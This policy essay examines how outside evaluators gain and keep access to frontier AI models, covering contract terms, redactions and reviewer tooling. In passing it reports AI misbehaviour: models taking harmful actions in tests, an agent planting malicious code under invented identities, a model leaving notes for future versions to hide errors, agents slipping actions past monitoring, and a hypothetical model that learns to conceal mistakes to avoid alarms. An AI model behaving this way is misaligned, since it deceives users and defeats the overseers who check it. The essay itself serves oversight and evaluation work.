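When deciding whether to publish, a reviewer should count only the risk of losing access that publishing adds. Suppose losing access would be a loss of 10 units, and the reviewer already has a 35% chance of losing it for unrelated reasons. If publishing raises that chance to 40%, the expected loss from publishing is 0.5 units rather than 4. A reviewer that counts the full 40% will be too cautious about publishing.

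The value of 10 may also be too high, because it assumes the reviewer will report freely in future. The argument for staying silent to protect access gets weaker the more often a reviewer uses it. If the reviewer expects to face the same choice and stay silent each time, its future reviews might be worth only 5. A 40% chance of losing them is then an expected loss of 2, which is less than the 3 units that publishing is worth.

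Minor findings are easier to suppress. A finding worth 0.3 units doesn't justify even a 5% risk of losing access, which is an expected loss of 0.5 units. But ten such findings are worth 3 units together, so the reviewer should publish them if putting all ten in one report carries the same 5% risk. Reviewers should therefore keep a list of claims they are inclined to drop and decide on the whole list at the end, preferably with someone who doesn't deal with the developer.

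Nobody can measure these units, and a reviewer can only guess at $p$. The calculation is mainly useful for seeing what a contract would have to change.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the AI Security Institute

Anthropic had given AISI unusually good access to its models. In April 2026, AISI was the only government organization outside the United States to receive the first Mythos model for safety testing, and it released findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also given government researchers models at several stages of development and used their findings to improve its defenses.

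On September 1, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as the generally available Claude Fable 5.1, but it lets vetted users do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks. Testing Fable as an ordinary customer would be a poor replacement for testing Mythos.

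Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI had studied this kind of behavior in Mythos 5 and would have been well placed to check the improvement before release.

Anthropic explained that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold it, but they had no confirmation at the time, according to Minval Politika's account of the original Financial Times story, *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

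Politico reported on September 24 that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until US officials had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered models the two companies launched on September 22, including Claude Opus 5.5.

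The White House request explains Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 better than retaliation against AISI does. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which draws on the Telegraph, states that the request led Anthropic to withhold the model. The request also applied to OpenAI. The only evidence of retaliation is timing. A few weeks before Mythos 5.1 came out, AISI had reported 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it.

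AISI has also kept publishing criticism of Mythos 5. In October it reported follow-up experiments in which the model continued its attack even after AISI told it that the target was a real person outside the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how AISI's researchers read the model's raw chains of thought for this work, so Anthropic had evidently not cut off all sensitive access after the original incident.

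The US explanation is incomplete. Ticong points out that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected US organizations, yet AISI was able to test it. AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its September release, which is hard to reconcile with a policy covering every new frontier model unless US officials had already finished with Astra. The reports don't give a date for the White House's request, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have confirmed that it acted on one.

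On October 12, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the US reversal. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told Bloomberg he was "very confident" AISI could test the latest models, but that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Nobody seems to have announced whether AISI has since received Mythos 5.1.

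Lack of access can also distort comparisons between companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* covers a later AISI evaluation that found GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding ways to attack a network. This compares OpenAI's recent models with an Anthropic model that AISI tested in April. The difference may partly reflect which models AISI had been able to test, so it does not establish that OpenAI's models are more dangerous than Anthropic's. A developer could avoid an unflattering comparison by withholding its latest model.

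Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation for the decision, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. So for most of September, AISI couldn't have been sure that the decision was unrelated to its August findings. A cautious institute in that position might soften its next report, even if the developer hadn't minded the last one.

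### Researchers without an agreement

Most academics who test models use ordinary accounts, without a special agreement with the developer, and safety tests often require prompts that the terms of those accounts forbid. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. That risk led Longpre and colleagues to propose a safe harbor in 2024, which is a promise made in advance not to punish people who stay within stated rules. The proposal asks developers for legal protection, so that they don't sue over good-faith safety research, and technical protection, so that they don't suspend accounts for it.

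Suspending a researcher's account can prevent a finding by cutting off data collection. Suppose a researcher plans to send 5,000 prompts to measure a jailbreak that works 1% of the time, and the developer suspends the account after 500. Five successes in 500 attempts would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 2.3%, compared with about 0.7% to 1.3% for 50 successes in 5,000. The researcher might still publish, but the developer could fairly reply that the estimate was imprecise. Suspensions probably also push outside research toward milder subjects, since the most dangerous prompts are the most likely to trigger one.

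Anthropic's exemptions from its usage policy are much narrower than a safe harbor, and one of its employees has to initiate them. Its bug bounty also lets people attack its models, but the company running a bug bounty normally decides which attacks it covers. Neither gives unaffiliated critics a general promise of protection.

Developers have a reasonable objection to exempting researchers from automatic blocks. A request for help with a weapon looks the same whether a researcher or an attacker sends it, and an attacker could claim to be doing research. A university could register the study and vouch for the account, which would let the developer keep the blocks for everyone else. But this would leave out researchers without a university affiliation, and it would work less well if the developer could reject studies it disliked.

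Even a generous safe harbor from a developer wouldn't bind prosecutors or other companies, and it wouldn't entitle anyone to an unreleased model. It would mainly help people who test products already on sale.

### Protecting a reviewer's access

Reviewers who need unreleased models want stronger guarantees. The table uses the earlier example of a finding worth 3 units and future reviews worth 10, with a 40% chance of losing those reviews. The effects are invented, so the order of the results means little.

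| Protection | Assumed effect | Net value of publishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | The reviewer has a 40% chance of losing 10 units | −1.0 |
| Notice and reasons | The reviewer has time to finish work worth 2 units | −0.2 |
| Public reporting of refusals | Fear of bad publicity cuts the chance to 25% | 0.5 |
| Appeal to a third party | Appeals restore access in half of cases | 1.0 |
| Access fixed for a term | The contract guarantees reviews worth 6 units | 1.4 |
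| Access required by law | The developer can't drop this reviewer | 3.0 |

Advance notice of losing access is the easiest protection to grant. After the US restricted foreign access to Mythos earlier in 2026, delegates from national AI safety institutes who met in Seoul asked to see relevant US government information before any similar action, according to Yoo (2026), *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*. Notice wouldn't have given AISI the model, but the October negotiations could have happened before the launch instead of six weeks after it. A developer can give a false reason for restricting access, but a reviewer can at least check a written reason later.

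Access for a fixed term protects reviewers more, provided the contract also covers models released after it is signed. Two years' access to a model is of little use if the company replaces that model after four months. Reviewers also come under pressure again as renewal approaches, so the parties should decide on renewal well before the reviewer's last report.

To report refusals publicly, a reviewer would publish a list of the models it asked for, with the date and the answer to each request. People learned of AISI's exclusion because someone talked to a newspaper, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged it in a letter to a parliamentary committee. METR's silent exit, by contrast, hides a withdrawal that readers would want to know about, though without it fewer than four companies might have taken part. As a compromise, METR could publish how many companies began and how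 many finished, without naming those that left.

An appeal needs a body to hear it, and Kalkar and colleagues describe adjudication bodies for AI evaluation as still at an early stage. An appeal would also have to be fast, because a reviewer who wins access a month after a model's release can no longer influence that release.

These contractual protections don't bind governments. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that a US executive order sets up a voluntary process for the US government to preview certain models before any other trusted partner. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that by August, according to people who spoke to CNBC, the companies needed government approval for their lists of partners with access to frontier models, although the White House called participation voluntary. A contract could still require the developer to tell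 the reviewer when a government has asked it to withhold a model, if the law allows.

Legislation is the strongest protection, but only if it protects the particular reviewer. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by a licensed organization. Illinois's audit law guarantees that someone will do the audit, but the developer hires the auditor, so an auditor that writes a harsh report could still lose its next contract.

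Parliament could require companies to let AISI test a model before selling it in Britain, but it couldn't make the US government allow them to share it. If the US government refused, the developer might have to keep the model off the British market, and AISI still couldn't test it.

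## Who controls what reviewers inside a company can publish

Reviewers have mostly tested models from outside, through an API. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to internal systems and staff. According to Anthropic, these evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and verify that a company keeps its safety commitments.

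The argument for letting outside reviewers work inside a company is that some problems appear long before a model is finished. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because it arose earlier in development. Apollo wants outsiders to examine whole training runs, including intermediate versions of the model, the rewards it received and the developer's response to warning signs. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives the example of GPT-5.6 Sol, which began leaving instructions during training for its future versions to hide errors from users. OpenAI published this finding itself, but an outsider who tested only the released model could easily have missed it.

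Evaluators inside a company work on its premises, with its equipment and under its terms. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring in July and August, both researchers were escorted, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found flaws, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report. It could redact the broad summary released to the public, and the researchers could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

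An evaluator who returns the company's laptop loses access to most of the evidence. If the developer later disputes the report, the evaluator may have only notes, so the contract should include a right to return and check the evidence.

Publication terms have varied even within METR's work for OpenAI. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI redacted parts of an "assurance checklist", some long extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions publicly and said that none affected the conclusions. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Lawyers might reasonably check a report for trade secrets, but a communications team also looks after the company's reputation.

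### The September pledges and the October talks

On September 12, Amodei called for embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to follow. Amodei wanted evaluators to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised them "employee-like access". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

OpenAI set out four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives developers time to fix problems before publication. This delay is normal for security flaws, which attackers could exploit as soon as they read about them. It is harder to justify for a finding that a model deceives its users, especially if the delay lasts until after the model's release.

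The negotiations were tougher than the pledges suggested. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that on October 5 both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators' reports said. The companies worried that the reports would reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators would take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

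The ban on working at two companies would strain such a small field. Separate teams of six at four developers would take up about half of METR's staff. An observer could also discourage employees from speaking frankly, and would let the company see what the evaluators suspected before the evaluators had finished their work.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that it reserved a right of approval for firms new to it. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

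Even under these replies, a developer could have a good deal of control over a report without approving all of it, if it can remove confidential information and also decides what counts as confidential. Reuters saw one contract that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A source familiar with past dealings said that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. But the companies' positions were changing, and by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have evolved, according to one of Reuters' sources.

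### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public.

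Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, Reuters reports. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the removed material. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

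These are probably the best terms any outside reviewer has publicly obtained from a developer. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are still off limits. Architecture could matter because, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, METR would need to know that before judging whether Anthropic could catch a dangerous plan by reading the model's chain of thought.

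METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators can challenge publicly |
| 3 | Employee-like | Similar to tier 2 |

SecureBio is in tier 1. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights afterwards. This makes some sense as a trial period, since a developer has little reason to trust a new reviewer with confidential information. But SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval both to publish its review and to move up from tier 1, which gives it a strong reason to be agreeable.

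Tier 1 is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's pledge of publication without editorial control. Anthropic says all its partnerships other than METR's are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. These partners include Faculty, which Anthropic pays directly, so the evaluator with the closest commercial ties to Anthropic may also be the least free to criticize it.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is more useful for understanding reviewers' access than their power, because a bank can't choose or remove its inspectors, while Anthropic chose METR and can presumably end the arrangement.

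### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them linked the firings to their contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual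 property, which he denies.

OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers because they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also says an internal investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It denies that it fired them, or has ever fired anyone, for raising safety concerns.

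Outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could also be partly true, because an employee who gave METR something confidential might regard that as part of the job while OpenAI regarded it as a breach. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers told OpenAI's safety committees in a letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

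Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. That didn't happen, at least not completely, since OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. The firings could have a longer-lasting effect on the remaining staff. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what the three fired employees shared or with whom, so a cautious employee may decide it is safest to tell evaluators very little. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing the three cases by publishing what employees may tell embedded evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

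### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was running pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. thezvi quotes the terms at length.

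Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. It will publish two reports.

METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success). OpenAI has tentatively agreed to a separate METR assessment of its monitoring, but the two have not settled the scope. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

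Goodfire will use its interpretability tools to help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That description seems fair, so the comparison below leaves out Goodfire's work. Dashes mark terms that are unclear from public accounts.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
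|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Under way since October | Four months | — | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 |
| Team | Six people | Six people | — | — |
| Open | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, monitoring systems | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety documents |
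| Closed | Customer data, privileged legal material, model architecture | Internal Slack, and material OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Internal Slack | Internal Slack, and models OpenAI has not selected |
| Who sets the questions | METR | Both, by agreeing on four claims | METR, within the chosen run | Both, by agreeing on a scope |
| Approval to publish | Not needed | Not needed for conclusions | — | No public results on internal-only models |
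| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because it is unfavorable | — | — |
| Public dispute | METR can question a redaction | Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions | — | — |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff only, with limits on publication | — | Approved staff only |

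Apollo can't publish information from an interview with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it (confirms it in an official statement) or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo can verify this from the system's logs, it can publish it. If the logs are missing, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest that monitoring was off. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

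This protects both OpenAI and readers from rumors and honest mistakes. It is least useful when the engineer's account is the only evidence, and those are the cases where interviews matter most. Asking for the attestation could also help OpenAI identify who had talked.

### Short of employee access

Altman promised employee-like access, but the November pilots do not provide it. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told NPR that the assessors have "very narrow scopes to their access" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). She added that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

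The approved list of employees is probably a bigger problem than the missing Slack access. An evaluator who knows what to look for can request a document, but employees outside the list may know about problems that the evaluator hasn't thought to ask about. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. That helps if they already know the person's name and the person is willing to let OpenAI know about the meeting.

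Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the research teams and chooses which staff they can interview. Approving team members could be an ordinary security check, but it could also let OpenAI keep out its harshest critics. A contract could allow OpenAI to reject people only for stated security reasons and let the evaluator publish the number of rejections.

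thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. A model's training records may show that a test found a problem but not that a manager decided to release the model anyway.

One argument for the pilots is that no law required OpenAI to let anyone in. thezvi welcomes them as a first step for that reason and calls the partners credible. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring showed that limited access can produce serious findings.

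METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over about a year before Anthropic gave it employee-like access, which gives some reason to expect wider access later. But in the week OpenAI fired him, Balesni saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised far more. The second assessments planned with METR and Transluce should show whether OpenAI is moving toward wider access. If they use approved lists as narrow as the current ones, it will be hard to describe the pilots as a step toward the access Altman promised.

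### What METR and Apollo asked for

In October, the evaluator METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose any redactions and limits on their access. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes fairly close to this, but OpenAI's does not. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's alignment assessment under the agreement is "less expansive" than METR's proposal, which called for a broad survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyze internal incidents. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens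 AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is still an allegation, but an assessment of a single training run would probably not cover most such incidents.

Apollo's principles, published on September 30, call for evaluations that test specific claims and report the results publicly. Its pilot with OpenAI does both. But Apollo had argued for persistent access equivalent to an employee's, and the pilot gave it four months and a list of approved staff. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step toward broader access and disclosure rights.

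Apollo and METR also differ on how an evaluation should begin. Testing claims that the developer has agreed to in advance makes the result harder for it to dismiss, but evaluators don't have to look for problems the claims don't cover. Even if Apollo confirmed all four of its claims, OpenAI's models might still give users dangerous medical advice or help criminals. A broad survey like the one METR proposed could find problems nobody had listed, but it would take longer and expose more of the company's secrets. It would make sense to agree on the main claims and reserve perhaps a fifth of the evaluators' time for questions they choose themselves.

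### One secret, three contracts

Suppose embedded evaluators find that a model hides serious mistakes in 12% of tests, up from 2% before the last stage of training. They trace the increase to a reward used in that stage, which gave the model extra points whenever the developer's monitoring system raised no alarm, so the model learned to avoid alarms by concealing mistakes. The developer considers the reward a trade secret and plans to reuse it for the next model.

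| Contract | What the report might say | What readers can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must approve | "We suggested improvements to training." | Whether the evaluators found anything serious |
| Redactions the evaluators can contest | "The model hides serious mistakes in 12% of tests, up from 2%. The developer removed our explanation of the cause. We believe readers need it." | What the cause was, and whether a proposed fix would address it |
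| Free publication | The full finding, including the reward and the plan to reuse it | Only what the evaluators failed to find out |

Requiring the developer's approval also makes clean reports less informative. Suppose 20 of every 100 reviews turn up a serious finding, and developers remove half of these findings from the published reports. Readers then see 90 reports that mention no serious finding, but 10 of them (11%) come from reviews that had one, and readers can't tell which. If evaluators can always disclose that the developer removed a serious finding, readers at least know which reports to doubt.

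Reviewers can contest redactions effectively only if the contract narrowly defines what the developer may remove. Anthropic lists training information as something that can be commercially sensitive. If a contract let a developer remove anything about training, the developer could cut the explanation for almost any bad behavior. A narrower clause could protect the exact reward formula but let reviewers say that training had rewarded the model for avoiding alarms. Other researchers could then test whether similar rewards cause concealment in open-weight models.

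OpenAI's promise to Apollo not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavorable is helpful but hard to enforce. The reward is secret and embarrassing, and nobody outside OpenAI could prove which reason led to its removal. A mediator whom both sides trust could read the full text and decide whether a summary would protect the secret. The mediator would need the power to rule against the developer, and would have to rule within days if the report is meant to inform a release.

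Evaluators can prepare for redactions by writing each conclusion to make sense without the secret evidence. They should also mark which conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR tried to do this wherever its conclusions were informed by nonpublic evidence, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

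Readers would learn the most from unrestricted publication, but it would reveal the reward to competitors and might show attackers how to get around the monitor. Few developers would admit evaluators on those terms. For most findings, it seems better to let developers redact only narrow categories of information, with the redactions open to challenge. For security flaws, developers could have a fixed period of, say, 30 days to make fixes, after which the evaluators could publish even if the fixes weren't finished.

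## Building review tools that the reviewer controls

Evaluators who work inside a company may have to use its laptops, but they can choose the software and models they use to check the company's research. Adan and colleagues distinguish control over an evaluation's design from control over the resources it runs on. They say a reviewer fully controls a resource only if the provider can't withdraw it at will, so free credits give only partial control. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who controlled only the design were never more than partly independent.

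A reviewer can assemble its own tools in seven steps:

1. List what must be checked. Write down each claim that matters, the evidence for it and a result that would show it to be false.
2. Use methods that need no language model wherever possible, such as rerunning code, recomputing statistics and checking formal proofs.
3. Choose one or more models for the remaining work.
4. Fix the versions. Keep a copy of an open-weight model's files. For a closed model, request a dated version and record the identifier that comes back with each answer. Save the prompts, settings and supporting software too.
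5. Calibrate the tools on work with known flaws and on work believed to be sound. Repeat this after any change to the model or prompt.
6. Have people read a random sample of the work, including reports in which the tools found nothing.
7. Log every prompt and raw answer, including refusals and crashes. An ordinary program should write the log, not the model doing the review.

The order of these steps matters because a reviewer who picks a model first will probably use it for work that a short script would do better. A reviewer who calibrates the tool before locking the model version may end up using a different tool from the one it tested.

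### Checks that need no language model

The automated safety research by Chen and colleagues shows how much a reviewer can check without a language model.

| Claim to check | How to check it | Language model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A method closed half the gap on a benchmark | Recompute the fraction from the raw scores | No |
| No agent resubmitted an unchanged method | Compare the submitted files | No |
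| The gains hold on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen | Retrain the small model and test it | No |
| The training data don't imitate the benchmark | Search for shared text, then for paraphrases | For the paraphrases |
| The benchmark measures deception | Expert judgment | Only to suggest problems |

Resubmitted methods made up two-thirds of the cheating that Chen and colleagues' monitoring flagged. Comparing files should catch most of these cases, no matter which company's model wrote the files.

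Simple arithmetic can also expose an impossible result. If a paper reports a success rate of 71.3% in 40 trials, something is wrong, because 28 successes would be 70% and 29 would be 72.5%.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested how much such checks catch. Dong took 74 correct scientific programs, each with a run log, a results file and a short report, and made a faulty copy of each. In 49 copies, the log, file and report disagreed. A script that traced every reported number to its source flagged all 49 and none of the originals. In the other 25 copies, Dong had written the same false number in all three places, and the script missed every one. A language model caught 23 of those, usually by working out the answer from the code, although two of these findings rested on wrong calculations.

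Rerunning the program can expose a consistent falsehood too, but the reviewer has to decide how closely the new results must match the reported ones. Dong's rerun missed four faults in results near zero because the software's default tolerance was larger than the errors.

In a separate test on data tables, a script written from the data's documentation caught 92 of 140 faulty tables. The model caught 65, and together they caught 112. The model missed every case of duplicated rows or a shuffled column, which can be detected only by comparing many rows, but it caught some mixed units and swapped columns that the script missed. The model flagged four of the 140 clean tables, and the script flagged none. This is fairly good evidence for running scripts first and then a model, though Dong worked alone and planted all the faults.

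Formal proof checkers are the strictest tools available. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and the checker tests every step against fixed rules of logic, regardless of who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. But the checker doesn't test whether the theorem means what the paper claims. A paper might prove that a monitor catches every deceptive action after defining "deceptive" as "flagged by the monitor". Lean would accept the proof, but the result would be worthless. Most AI safety research is also experimental, so reviewers will seldom have a proof to check.

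### Choosing the reviewing model

For the remaining work, the reviewer can use the developer's own model, a rival's model or an open-weight model on hardware it controls.

| | Developer's model | Rival's model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | May be the best available | May be the best available | About four months behind the best closed models |
| Cost | Often free, through credits | List price, or the rival's credits | Hardware and staff |
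| Confidentiality | The developer can read the reviewer's suspicions | The rival can read the developer's secrets | Prompts stay with the reviewer |
| Who can change it | The developer | The rival | The reviewer |
| Likely error overlap with the developer's AI | Probably the highest | Lower, but not zero | Unknown if it learned from the developer's model |

The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI, which compared the best open and closed models released between January and May 2026 on its index of general ability. The average gap was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

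Finding flaws in mathematics papers is closer to a reviewer's job. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) describes a test of this skill that uses 717 flaws from 200 preprints. Most were unplanted mistakes that authors corrected in later versions.

| Model | Type | Flaws found (of 717) | Serious flaws found (of 47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 77.4% | 95.7% |
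| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 54.1% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 53.8% | 80.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 51.5% | 89.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 48.8% | 68.1% |
| K2-Horizon (largest version) | Open-weight | 35.7% | 55.3% |

GPT-6 Astra was far ahead overall, finding more of the flaws than six open-weight models combined (555 against 526). Its lead may be somewhat exaggerated, because it reported about 15 problems per paper, compared with two to seven for the others, and the scoring didn't penalize false alarms. GLM-5.3 did about as well as Claude Opus 5.5, so a reviewer without Astra would lose little by using GLM-5.3 instead of Opus. Comparing GLM-5.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol is less fair, because Sol ran at a medium reasoning setting and GLM-5.3 at its maximum.

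Zubeldia and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, one with 8 billion parameters and the other built on a 14-billion-parameter model. Both were designed specifically to review papers, but each found less than 3% of the planted errors. A reviewer who wants an open-weight model therefore needs hardware for a large one.

GLM-5.3 has 743 billion parameters, which at one byte each would take up about 743 gigabytes of memory. They would fit on eight H200 processors with 141 gigabytes each. Renting those processors at the $4 an hour assumed earlier would cost $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year, but most reviewers would need them only for days at a time. The 500 reading passes in the earlier example (500 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens) cost $3,000 at list prices. If the rented machine processed 10,000 input tokens a second and generated 1,000 output tokens a second,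 the same job would take about 19 hours and cost roughly $620. The reviewer would also need someone who could set up the machine.

An open-weight model can also cost less per result. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) compares an open and a closed model at finding memory-safety flaws in code. With detailed instructions, the two models found about the same number of previously unpublished flaws per audit, at $0.17 per flaw for the open model and $0.67 for the closed one. Without the instructions, the closed model tended to be better and more consistent. Only 10 of the 25 flaws that the open model found with detailed instructions appeared in all three of its audits, so a reviewer should budget for several runs.

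Confidentiality may determine which model a reviewer can use. A developer that lets evaluators see its training code will almost certainly forbid them to send it to a competitor, so they can't use a rival's model for the most sensitive material. An open-weight model can run inside the developer's building without sending anything out. If a reviewer rents hardware instead, it should check who owns the cloud company, since Google develops its own models and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic.

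*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) advises researchers to use an open-weight model whenever possible, and to explain how they dealt with the risks if they use a closed one. A sensible default for safety reviews would be to run a large open-weight model on all the material, and also run the strongest available closed model from another company on whatever isn't confidential. The earlier cross-model experiments suggest the second model would catch some flaws the first missed.

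### Objections to open-weight and rival models

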